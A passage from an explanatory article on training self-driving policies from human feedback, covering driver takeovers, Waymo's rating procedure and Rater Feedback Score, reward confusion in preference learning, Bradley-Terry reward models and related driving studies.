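### Tired, nervous and inexperienced drivers

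All these methods depend on when the person chooses to act, which varies from person to person. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily an artificial expert took over in a simulation. An expert that acted too early had to do more of the driving and kept the policy out of situations it could have learned from. An expert that almost never acted taught the policy very little. In another test, on a racing game, the expert gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. With this expert, Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice human to have a similar effect.

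Even the length of a takeover matters. When Li and colleagues asked the person to take over less often but for longer, HACO's success rate fell from 83% to 40%. Policies also learn the habits people show during takeovers, such as slowing down when they rescue a car. The HACO policies drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions.

A takeover can also mislead training because it doesn't record the driver's reason. If the driver saw a pedestrian whom the sensors missed, Expert Intervention Learning will mark the steering and speed in the few metres before the takeover as bad, although both may have been fine for an empty street. More takeovers can average out some of these errors, but not if drivers keep taking over because of something missing from the policy's inputs.

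Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, propose having a second program, the gating agent, monitor the policy and request help, so that the person no longer decides when to take over. After driving for a few steps, the person answers two questions: whether the request was justified, and whether this stretch of her driving was better than her previous one. The gating agent learns from her answers. The policy learns from a reward of −1 for the action just before each request and 0 for all its other actions. It never copies the person, who may drive badly.

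The researchers recruited students who were new to MetaDrive and added random delays and changes of speed to make their control worse. After 20,000 steps, the policy trained with the gating agent reached its destination in 40% of test drives, compared with 17% for proxy value propagation. With the gating agent, the students were involved in only 7,900 of the steps and reported less stress, whereas proxy value propagation required their attention throughout. But the policy's success rate was still poor, and it averaged nearly six safety violations per test drive.

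The gating agent also has to learn when to request help while the policy is still learning to drive. A missed request in a simulator causes only a simulated crash, but on a road somebody would have to watch the car in case the agent failed to request help, which would remove most of the saving in attention. The person might also have to take the wheel at short notice without having followed the scene.

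The table compares success rates across four studies that used MetaDrive with real people. HG-DAgger had about 50,000 steps in both of its trials.

| | Li and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training steps* | 30,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| *Person's controls* | Steering wheel | Keyboard | Gamepad | Keyboard, with delays |
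| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% | | |
| Expert Intervention Learning | | | 1% | |
| HACO | 83% | 14% | 11% | |
| Proxy value propagation | | 86% | 46% | 17% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | | | 76% | |
| Gating agent | | | | 40% |

HACO and proxy value propagation did far better in the studies that introduced them than in any later one. Shorter training explains part of the gap, but HACO fell from 83% to 14% in a study that trained it for more steps. The controls and the people also changed, and each team presumably knew best how to tune and supervise its own method. Peng and colleagues also reported the best version of each policy from training, which raises every score in their column. The ranking within a column is therefore more informative than any single percentage, and none of the percentages predicts how much a safety driver could teach a car on a real street.

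### Takeovers from a whole fleet

On real streets, takeovers are much rarer than in these experiments. HACO's supervisor drove for 28% of the training steps. Nuro's rate was one takeover every 646 miles, or about 32 hours. If each takeover lasted ten seconds, the safety driver would be driving less than 0.01% of the time. At ten labels a second, one HG-DAgger round of 2,000 labels would need 20 such takeovers, which is about 13,000 miles of testing.

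At that rate, nearly all the data supports only the weakest of the three conclusions, that the driving was tolerable. A developer who followed Peng and colleagues and drew half of each batch from the person's driving would use each second of that driving more than 10,000 times as often as each second of the policy's, so a single needless takeover could have a large influence. Takeovers also become rarer as the policy improves, and those that remain come increasingly from the long tail, where one example is of little help in understanding the next.

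Carmakers can reach many more drivers through systems that customers supervise themselves, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). These drivers resemble Xue and colleagues' students more than the supervisor whom Spencer and colleagues trained to take over as consistently as possible. A customer may take the wheel to avoid a collision, but also because she is impatient behind a van, prefers another route or wants to park. If training treated every takeover as evidence of bad driving, the policy would learn to nudge past vans because impatient drivers had taken over behind them.

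California's disengagement reports, which the state has since dropped, had a similar problem. The figure people usually took from them was miles per takeover, which was in effect Kendall and colleagues' reward applied to a whole company. A company could raise it without changing its driving policy, by testing on easier roads or telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over.

A developer has more information than the public did, because it holds the sensor data from before and after each takeover. It can simulate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over, and drop the takeover from the training data if the car would have passed the van safely. But the simulation has to predict how the oncoming cyclist would have reacted, and an engineer or rater still has to judge the close cases.

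## What does one overall score for a drive hide?

A rater who watches a recording of the van scene can take everything into account: how early the car swung out, how much room it left beside the van's door, whether it made the oncoming cyclist brake, and how long it hesitated beforehand. A single mark that sums this up, say 6 out of 10, is a *holistic score*. Such scores are easy to compare, but a 6 doesn't indicate what the policy should change.

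One difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each step of a drive contributed to its score. A 20-second clip recorded ten times a second has 200 steps, and a reward model usually treats the clip's score as the sum of their rewards. If a clip lost two points, a reward of −2 at a single step explains the loss, but so does −0.01 at every step.

The 6 also combines safety, legality, comfort and progress. A car that passed too close to the van might get the same score as one that passed safely after a long, pointless wait, even though the first should drive more cautiously next time and the second less cautiously.

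### How Waymo's raters arrive at a score

The rating procedure for Waymo's open dataset, as Xu and colleagues describe it, deals with much of the timing problem before anyone gives a mark:

1. A rater watches the whole clip and works out what the car should have done. She then picks the *critical moment*, the earliest frame in which the event is visible to the cameras and the car has begun to respond, for example by braking. She also writes down why she chose it.
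2. A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories for the five seconds after that moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and picks a varied set, usually fewer than 12.
3. The rater chooses three of these. At least one must be appropriate driving, and the other two should handle the situation differently, and possibly worse.
4. She gives each of the three 10 points and takes some off for every fault.

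| Aspect | What counts as a fault | Points off |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, a near-miss or another unsafe condition | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, including the rules about emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Needless lane changes, hesitation, or overreacting to distant road users | 1 |

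The deductions add up, and if a trajectory has several faults, the rater can take off more to reflect how serious they are together.

The critical moment narrows 200 steps to one decision and the five seconds after it. This helps a lot, but those five seconds still contain 50 steps, and the mark doesn't show whether the problem was the swing out, the speed beside the van or the return to the lane.

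The procedure does less to separate the aspects. The car can get an 8 because it passed dangerously close to the van, or because it hesitated and then braked for no reason. If a rater counts each of the five faults at most once and makes no extra deductions, there are 32 combinations of faults but only nine possible marks. The marks 7, 6 and 5 can each come from six combinations. A safety fault plus a legal fault gives a 6, even though Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. Raters may well use their extra deductions to keep such a trajectory below 6, but then the size of the deduction depends on the rater.

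### When two faults always occur together

A reward model can sometimes separate the aspects of a drive by comparing the scores of many clips. If some clips contain only a near-miss and others only hard braking, their scores show how much each one lowers the score. But this doesn't work if the two always occur together.

Suppose that in every rated clip with hard braking, the car also had a near-miss, and that there were no near-misses without hard braking. The raters gave all these clips an 8. They took off two points for the near-miss and thought the braking was justified. Clips with neither got a 10. A simple reward model starts from 10 and subtracts one penalty for a near-miss and another for hard braking. Any two penalties that add up to 2 reproduce every mark exactly:

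| Penalty for a near-miss | Penalty for hard braking | Clip with both | Hard braking alone | Near-miss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Only the top row matches what the raters thought. If a child steps out from behind the van and the car brakes hard and stops with plenty of room, the three models score the drive 10, 8 and 9. The model in the middle row is the dangerous one, because it also gives a perfect 10 to a car that passes close to the van without slowing down. A policy trained on that model would learn to avoid braking hard, even when hard braking is needed.

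The developer needs clips in which one fault occurs without the other, and these may be rare. A thousand more clips in which the two faults coincide wouldn't help. Testing the models on clips they hadn't seen wouldn't help either, because the faults coincide in those too and all three models predict every mark correctly.

Researchers call this problem *causal confusion*, meaning that a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the narrower term "reward confusion" when this happens to a reward model. It also describes a well-known related problem in the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and policies could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

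*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that the damage can be severe. The study used three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. For each task, a program used the known true reward to decide which of two attempts was better. The researchers trained a reward model for each task on 52,326 of these preferences, then trained a policy to maximise the reward model's output.

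The reward models picked the better of two unseen attempts 93% to 98% of the time. But policies trained on them succeeded in only 10% of attempts at reaching, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true rewards. The reward models also scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the failure came from the reward models, not the later training.

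In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the patient's face from the front, so getting closer to the mouth almost always meant moving further in that direction. The reward model learned to reward the direction of movement rather than closeness to the mouth, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, good attempts happened to involve slightly faster joint movement, so the arm learned to fold itself up and spin.

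Removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as the joint speeds, helped the reaching robot a great deal. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the model needed. Accuracy on unseen preferences was consistently a poor predictor of policy quality. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

The percentages don't apply to cars, because they come from robot arms with a program in place of the human rater. But the same thing could easily happen in driving, where hard braking, swerving and close passes tend to occur within the same few seconds.

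### Asking for the reason

Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter. Waymo's raters already have to identify a fault before deducting points for it, so recording the faults beside the total should take little extra time. In the example above, they would only have needed to write "near-miss" beside each 8.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tested this idea with driving. They showed people two simulated drives and asked which they preferred, then which feature was most responsible for the difference. The seven features included speed, distance from other cars and distance from the middle of the lane.

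The method assumes that a person names feature f with probability proportional to exp(β·w·d), where w is how much the feature matters to her, d is how much the two drives differ in it, and β is how reliably she answers. In this example, the three pairs of penalties in the table above are equally likely and β is 1. A rater compares a clip that has both faults with one that has neither, and prefers the clean one. Her preference is equally probable under all three pairs, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

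Then she names the near-miss as the reason. There is an 88% chance she would do this if the true penalties were 2 and 0, 50% if they were 1 and 1, and 12% if they were 0 and 2. This answer raises the probability of the correct model from 33% to 59%, and three such answers raise it to 84%.

Basu and colleagues had ten students answer 20 questions that included the feature question and 20 that didn't. The students then compared the resulting drives in ten new scenes, and chose the one based on feature questions 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people's preferences were more consistent when they had to name a feature, which may be because the method chose pairs of drives that differed in only a few ways. In simulation, letting people answer "I don't know" improved the results further.

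The comparison used equal numbers of questions, though, and a two-part question takes longer to answer, so the gain per minute of a rater's time is probably smaller. The method also needs a list of features that people can understand. If a rater worries that somebody is about to open the van's door and the list doesn't include that, she has to name something else or say she doesn't know.

A newer method lets people tick several reasons for a preference, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot avoiding obstacles. Their network predicts both the reward and the ticked reasons from the same internal layer. Training on the reasons can therefore improve that layer, but the predicted reward need not depend on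 them.

They also tried regularisation, a remedy that takes no human time. It penalises the reward model for giving large rewards to single steps and for changing the reward abruptly from one step to the next. In policy training, the researchers added the learned reward to an ordinary task reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows how often three annotators preferred each policy in blind comparisons, and how often the robot reached its goal without a collision.

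| Reward model trained on | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 | Reached goal, weight 0.1 | Reached goal, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33% | 23% | 67% | 65% |
| Preferences and reasons | 65% | 67% | 73% | 68% |
| Preferences with regularisation | 68% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| All three | 67% | 80% | 78% | 73% |

Adding reasons greatly improved a reward model that had otherwise been trained only on preferences. But regularisation without reasons did at least as well, and adding reasons to regularisation didn't make the annotators like the result any better. The study had too few annotators and comparisons to rule out a benefit, but it makes sense to try regularisation before paying for reason labels. Nayak and colleagues don't report how long the labels took.

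Regularisation could be a drawback in driving because it favours a reward of −0.01 at each of 200 steps over −2 at a single step. A near-miss lasts only a moment, so the reward model may also penalise the harmless driving before and after it.

### Separating danger from taste

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used the reasons for preferences to change how strongly each preference counted. They tested this in a car-racing game where driving onto the grass was unsafe. A person watched two short clips and first said whether each was safe. If only one was safe, the method recorded a preference of 1 for it. If both were safe, the person chose the better one, and the method recorded a preference of 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The reward model therefore learned to separate safe from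 unsafe driving more sharply than fast from slow.

Asking for justifications added little time. A question with a justification took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 to 7.4 seconds for a plain preference, so 500 questions took about 66 minutes instead of 59 to 62. With justifications, the car almost never drove on the grass, but it also slowed down for bends and covered less of the track. That trade-off would suit a city but not a race.

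A second person then answered the same 600 questions. Excluding questions that either person skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of those in which at least one clip was unsafe and 23% of those in which both were safe. If drivers differ in the same way, an overall score combines a judgement that most people share with one that depends on the rater, and the two can't be separated afterwards. Keeping them separate also limited the harm from mistakes. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about safe clips, the car trained with justifications drove only slightly worse. But it drove much worse when more than about 15% of the safety answers were wrong.

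These justifications don't eliminate causal confusion, however, because they indicate that a clip was unsafe but not which part of the picture made it so. The car still drove fairly well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but it did much worse when they changed both, probably because the reward model had learned to associate grey with good driving and green with bad.

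In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, people named the most serious danger in the clip they rejected. Each question took about nine seconds. The researchers could then decide how much each danger should count. When they gave grass slightly less weight than potholes, the car drove onto the grass to keep its distance from the potholes. In the van scene, a similar choice of weights could send the car much too far into the oncoming lane.

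### Ranking the rules in advance

Experts can also decide which faults matter most before anyone rates a drive. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a method that the developer nuTonomy used on its cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules ranked by priority, each with a measure of how badly a drive breaks it. The ranking can be partial, so some rules may not be ranked against each other.

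To compare two drives, a program finds the most important rule that each one breaks and prefers the drive whose rule is less important. If that rule is the same for both, it prefers the drive with the smaller violation. If the two rules have no ranking, or neither drive breaks any rule, the program gives no answer. In the example with the three models, experts would rank near-misses above hard braking, and the program could always report which rule decided the outcome.

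*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested such a rulebook against public opinion. Experts at the self-driving company Motional wrote 14 rules, including avoiding collisions, keeping clear of pedestrians and parked cars, and staying in the lane. Separately, 65 people compared videos of simulated drives and picked the more reasonable one in each pair. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

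The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs. On the rest, its ranking matched the crowd's combined judgement 78.9% of the time. The median annotator matched that judgement 84.1% of the time, so the rulebook came fairly close to a typical person. Annotators split 60 to 40 or more evenly on 180 of the pairs, so no model could have matched the crowd reliably on every pair.

A rulebook's weakness is that a small violation of a higher-ranked rule can outweigh a large violation of a lower-ranked one. Suppose the experts rank keeping to the correct side of the road above leaving room beside parked vehicles. One car crosses the centre line by ten centimetres and gives a parked van plenty of room. Another stays on its own side and passes within a few centimetres of the van's door. The second car ranks higher under the rulebook, as long as it doesn't touch the van.

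A developer could instead learn the weights from people's answers, as Helou and colleagues also did with several models, but this requires data in which the violations occur separately. Most of their 14 kinds of violation were uncorrelated, though some were inevitably correlated, such as hitting a pedestrian and failing to keep clear of one.

After the experts have written the rules, ranking another pair of drives costs almost nothing, provided the software has the position of everything in the scene. The evidence is limited to sunny weather and simple roads without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, where other road users did not react to the car. The crowd raters were members of the public who had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving experience but were not trained as raters. They had trouble judging comfort and speed from the videos, and sometimes couldn't tell whether a collision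 had happened.

### What a list of rules leaves out

Only about 4% of the drives in Helou and colleagues' dataset broke no rules, and the average drive broke four. The researchers deliberately chose difficult trade-offs, but real driving contains them too, and a person can often see that breaking a rule was right. Xu and colleagues use this to argue for human ratings. Rule-based scores usually penalise a car heavily for driving partly off the road, but it may have to do that to avoid a crash. It may also have to swerve uncomfortably around a falling scooter. A program that checks for collisions needs the position and future path of each object, which it can't easily get for a flock of birds. A rater can score all of these scenes without anyone having written a rule for them.

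People may also not know what they want until they see it. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which people thought they wanted an automated car to drive as they do, but preferred a more defensive one. Rules based on what those people said beforehand would have been wrong.

A holistic score can therefore reflect things a checklist misses, but a reward model can learn them only if its inputs show what the rater was reacting to. Tien and colleagues tested this in the feeding task by hiding the food from the reward model. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spill the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. As with takeovers, if a rater reacts to something missing from the inputs, such as a hand on the van's door handle, the model will attach the penalty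 to something else.

A reward model may fail to infer what matters even when its inputs contain all the relevant information. In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues' reward model had enough measurements to determine whether the robot had scratched the itch, but it failed to do so even with more data and a larger network. When they added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, the robot did far better. This suggests that rules can be useful even where people give the final mark. A developer could compute violations such as "passed too close" or "crossed the centre line" and give them to the reward model along with the sensor data. Raters could still decide that crossing the line was right in a particular scene.

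## How can a few human ratings train a whole system?

Waymo's open dataset has public ratings for 479 scenes, with three rated trajectories in each, for a total of 1,437 ratings. A policy that replans ten times a second produces that many plans in under two and a half minutes, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each plan it tries. Developers can train a reward model to predict the ratings that people would give, or compare each new plan with trajectories that people have already rated. They can also look for human judgement in data they already have, such as recordings of ordinary driving, instead of collecting new ratings.

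### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model can learn from marks, but many developers train it on comparisons, in which a rater only has to pick the better of two drives. Two raters can prefer the same drive without agreeing on what a 6 means. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every trajectory a positive strength s and assumes that a rater picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

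P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A reward can be negative but a strength can't, so each strength is written as the exponential of a reward, s = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the same function as in Cai and colleagues' penalty for takeovers. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

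Suppose 8 out of 10 raters prefer a careful pass around the van to waiting behind it. The odds are 4 to 1, so the careful pass should score ln 4, or 1.39, more than waiting. If 7 out of 10 prefer waiting to a fast pass, waiting should score ln(7/3), or 0.85, more than the fast pass. If the fast pass scores 0, waiting scores 0.85 and the careful pass scores 2.23. Nobody compared the careful pass with the fast one, but the formula predicts that about 90% of raters would prefer the careful one.

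A neural network computes r from the scene and the trajectory, and training reduces the penalty −log σ(r_preferred − r_other). Suppose an untrained network gives the careful pass 0.5 and the fast pass 1.0, and a rater prefers the careful one. With these scores, the rater's choice has a probability of 38%, and the penalty is 0.97. Training raises the careful pass's score and lowers the fast pass's. Once they reach 1.2 and 0.2, the probability is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. The same network scores every trajectory, so training also changes the scores of passes that no rater has seen.

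The reward model can then replace the raters. The policy generates several trajectories for a scene, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually also penalize large changes from the original policy, because the reward model is reliable only for trajectories similar to those the raters compared.

Paul Christiano suggested predicting ratings in *Efficient feedback*, then tested the idea with colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People chose between short clips of policies playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots, and had to judge less than 1% of what the policies did. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, an early application to driving, used people's preferences to make the other road users in a simulator behave more realistically.

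The formula discards some of what raters know. If a developer turns Waymo's marks into comparisons, a 10 against a 9 counts the same as a 10 against a 4. Adding five points to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so the rewards don't show whether the better of two trajectories was good enough to drive. An 8 to 2 split is also ambiguous. All ten raters may have slightly preferred the careful pass, with two happening to choose the other, or eight may have been patient people and two in a hurry. A single reward model treats both cases alike and would train the car to drive the same way for everyone.

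### Teaching a car one driver's taste

A policy that learns from many drivers mostly copies the most common response, such as staying behind a slow cyclist, even if some customers would rather pass. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, address this in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, TrajHF, fine-tunes such a policy towards a chosen driving style, in this case an aggressive one.

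The original policy learned from up to 6 million samples from 487,812 clips. The preference dataset had 4,489 clips, less than 1% as many, with 78,041 frames. The team used 3,835 of these clips for training and kept the rest for validation and testing.

They first searched for suitable clips by hand, which was too slow. They then sorted takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to write rules or train models that find scenes where driving style matters. Other rules pick the frame in which the speed or direction starts to change, and people check a random sample. Even an impatient driver's takeover behind the van is useful here, as long as it is sorted into the right class.

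In TrajHF, humans decide which recorded drives show the wanted style. In each of these scenes, the policy generates eight trajectories, and each one's reward falls with its distance from the path the human drove. The reward gives equal weight to the average distance over four seconds and the distance at the end. TrajHF has no reward model and doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so a trajectory with a reward of −1 becomes more likely if the group's average is −2. A small extra term keeps the policy close to its original behaviour.

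For the main test, Li and colleagues chose 199 scenes in which the original policy was clearly far from the wanted style. Five professional annotators compared trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. They judged the TrajHF policy's trajectories to be as good as the original's or better in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a policy that simply imitated the same clips. Because ties count as successes, a policy identical to the original would have scored 100%. Annotators still preferred the original to TrajHF in 25% of cases and to imitation in 35%, even though the scenes were chosen for the original's failures.

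TrajHF also did better than imitation at preserving ordinary driving. On normal clips, TrajHF lowered the policy's mean displacement error from 1.04 to 0.91, while imitation raised it to 1.23. But the TrajHF policy's trajectories became less varied, and the best of them was farther from the human's path than before (0.58, up from 0.37). This would be a disadvantage in a car that generates many candidate trajectories and has another program choose among them.

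The TrajHF team considered displacement error a poor measure of style, so it used human annotators. Yet TrajHF's reward is itself a displacement error. The reward probably works as well as it does because every target path already shows the desired style. The team did not count collisions in any of its tests on Li Auto's own data, which is an important gap for a policy trained to drive aggressively.

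### Reusing the marks that raters have given

Waymo's *Rater Feedback Score* needs no reward model. It compares a new plan with the three trajectories that raters marked in the same scene, and gives the plan roughly the mark of the one it resembles. Xu and colleagues define it as follows:

1. Measure the plan's distance from each rated trajectory after 3 seconds and after 5 seconds, both along the direction of travel and sideways.
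2. Divide each distance by a threshold. At 3 seconds, the thresholds are 4 metres along and 1 metre sideways. At 5 seconds, they are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. All four shrink at low speed. The multiplier is 0.5 for a starting speed v below 1.4 metres a second, 1 from 11 metres a second, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4)/9.6 in between.
3. Call the larger of the two ratios d and the rater's mark m. The plan scores m × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0). Inside the thresholds, an area called the *trust region*, it gets the full mark. At twice the threshold it gets a tenth of it.
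4. At each of the two times, keep the best of the three scores. Average the two results, and raise the average to 4 if it is lower.

Suppose the car approaches the van at 6.2 metres a second, about 14 miles an hour. The multiplier is then 0.75, so the thresholds are 3 and 0.75 metres at 3 seconds, and 5.4 and 1.35 metres at 5 seconds. The raters scored a careful pass 10, waiting behind the van 8, and a fast pass 6. The new plan starts like the careful pass but speeds up beside the van.

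| Rated trajectory | Mark | Plan's position at 3 s | Score at 3 s | Plan's position at 5 s | Score at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful pass | 10 | 1.5 m ahead, 0.6 m to the side | 10 | 8.1 m ahead, 0.5 m to the side | 3.2 |
| Fast pass | 6 | 2.4 m behind, 0.6 m to the side | 6 | 2.7 m behind, 0.5 m to the side | 6 |
| Waiting | 8 | 10 m ahead, 2 m to the side | 0.04 | 27 m ahead, 2 m to the side | 0 |

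The 3.2 is 10 × 0.1^0.5, since d = 8.1/5.4 = 1.5. The best scores are 10 at 3 seconds and 6 at 5 seconds, so the plan gets their average, 8. But no rater has seen this plan, and a rater might well object to a car that accelerates past a door somebody is about to open. The result also depends on which trajectories the raters happened to mark, and without the fast pass the plan would get 6.6.

The trust region is wide for a scene like this. After 3 seconds, a plan could be 70 centimetres closer to the van than the careful pass and still get a 10. The score also doesn't cover anything between the two measurements, so a car could clip the van after 4 seconds without losing any points.

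The floor of 4 hides differences among bad plans. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a plan that turned right where all the rated trajectories turned left got a 4. In another, a plan got a 4 because it ran at high speed between a rated lane change and a rated trajectory that stayed in lane. A sensible manoeuvre would also get a 4 if it resembled none of the three rated trajectories. In reinforcement learning, a policy whose plans all score 4 in a scene can't learn from the score which of them to prefer.

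Waymo checked the score by improving a simple model in ways that ought to help in difficult scenes. Training on the dataset raised the score from 7.14 to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several plans at test time raised it to 7.39. These results show that the score responds to changes engineers expect to be improvements, but not that raters would give the new plans the same marks if they saw them.

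Xu and colleagues also compared the score with *average displacement error* (ADE), the mean distance between a plan and the recorded path, across 19 entries to Waymo's competition. The two measures agreed only loosely. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors but scored below most others, while HMVLM had a larger error than many and scored near the top. Picking models by displacement error would therefore often lead a developer to different ones than picking by the raters' scores.

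### The score as a reward

The Rater Feedback Score can also train a policy, because a program can compute it for any number of plans in a rated scene. Three entries in Waymo's competition allow a rough comparison. All three use the language model Qwen2.5 and write out their reasoning before planning.

| Entry | Other driving data used | Reward in reinforcement learning | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|---|
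| AutoVLA | nuPlan, nuScenes | Displacement error | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | None | No reinforcement learning | 7.736 |
| Poutine | CoVLA | Rater Feedback Score | 7.986 |

Poutine scored 0.43 higher than AutoVLA, which fits the idea that raters' scores make a better reward than distance from a recording. But the two also trained on different data and used different styles of written reasoning. HMVLM beat AutoVLA by 0.18 without any reinforcement learning, so differences other than the reward matter too. Poutine also benefited from training on the metric that decided the competition.

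*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports a score of 8.135 on the hidden test set using only 120 rated frames, the best published result as of October 2026. The next best is 8.079, from the model DriveMA-4B.

They started from Alpamayo 1.5, an existing driving model that writes its reasoning and then builds a trajectory in ten steps. They left the model unchanged and trained a small controller that decides how strongly the written reasoning should influence the trajectory at each step. A weight of 1 reproduces the original model, 0 removes the reasoning's influence, and 2 doubles it. To score a weight at a given step, they applied it at that step only, let the model finish the plan, and computed the Rater Feedback Score. With seven weights and ten steps, one pass yields 70 scored plans for each human-rated frame, or 8,400 across all 120 frames.

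The controller raised the score only slightly, from 8.236 to 8.303, on 358 rated frames that Seo and Joa kept out of training, so most of the result came from a model that had learned to drive on other data. Using the same score to fine-tune the part of Alpamayo that builds trajectories lowered the result to 8.191. With so few ratings, adjusting one narrow aspect of a good policy worked better than retraining a large part of it. Even the controller got slightly worse on the held-out frames after its second round of training.

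### Preferences inferred from recorded driving

Developers can use recordings of human driving in place of human ratings. If a model generates several versions of a scene, a developer can rank them by assuming that people would prefer the one closest to what people did in the recording. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) uses this assumption to improve the simulated traffic in which developers test cars. Otherwise, annotators would have to watch up to 128 road users at once and rank the results.

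For each recorded scene, the model generated 64 versions. A program ranked them by closeness to the recording, labelled the closest 16 as preferred and the furthest 16 as not preferred, and formed 16 pairs. It measured closeness by comparing collisions, distance from the edge of the road and from others, control effort and speed, with the most weight on collisions. It matched similar moments even if they happened at different times, so a car that did the right thing half a second late would not count as wholly wrong.

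The pairs then went into the Bradley-Terry formula, but without a separate reward model. A version's reward is how much more likely the model has become to generate it since fine-tuning began, measured on a logarithmic scale. At the start, both versions in a pair have a reward of 0, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the method's two constants are both 1 and training doubles the likelihood of the preferred version and halves that of the other, the rewards differ by ln 4 and the formula gives the preferred version an 80% chance.

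The model improved from 0.721 to 0.739 on Waymo's measure of realism, while a model with a hundred times as many parameters scored 0.761. When Tian and Goel ranked the versions by displacement error alone, realism fell to 0.714. Imitating the best-ranked versions without using the rejected ones raised realism only to 0.723. The amount of data also mattered, since fine-tuning with about one ranking for every two training scenes left the model worse than before.

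No human rater checked these results. The realism measure uses the same features as the ranking, so the test favors the method. The choice of features also largely determines what counts as preferred. When the ranking used only comfort, realism fell to 0.705 because the road users collided more often.

The method's assumption suits simulated traffic better than the car's own driving. If most recorded drivers wait behind the van, realistic traffic should mostly wait too, but the car should be free to pass.

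*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to the car's own plans and adds rules. Its planner, EMPlan, proposes many trajectories. A program keeps the quarter closest to the recorded path and labels each of these desirable, undesirable or in between. The program scores a trajectory by adding the logarithms of separate marks for resembling human driving, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, and a mix of progress, time to collision and comfort. The logarithm of a mark near zero is a large negative number, so good progress can't make up for a collision.

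This replaces a rater's judgment of which plans are safe. The team tested EMPlan on the NAVSIM benchmark, whose simulator also supplied the rule scores for training, so the test can't show where those rules differ from a rater's opinion. The first filter may also discard every plan that goes around the van if the recorded driver waited.

### A stand-in for a racing driver

In motor racing, engineers adjust a car's suspension, aerodynamics and power delivery, and a professional driver tries each set-up in a simulator and describes how it handles. These drivers have little time, so *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to stand in for them. The policy replaces the driver's feedback on the car rather than expert ratings of driving.

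The team rewarded the stand-in for both progress along the track and closeness to a professional's line, because one that was merely fast might exploit a quirk of the simulator and favour a car that no person could drive. They set a minimum for closeness, and its weight adjusts during training to maintain it. The policy is also rewarded for predicting its path over the next moments. This helps with credit assignment, because a car that enters a corner too fast may only lose time several seconds later.

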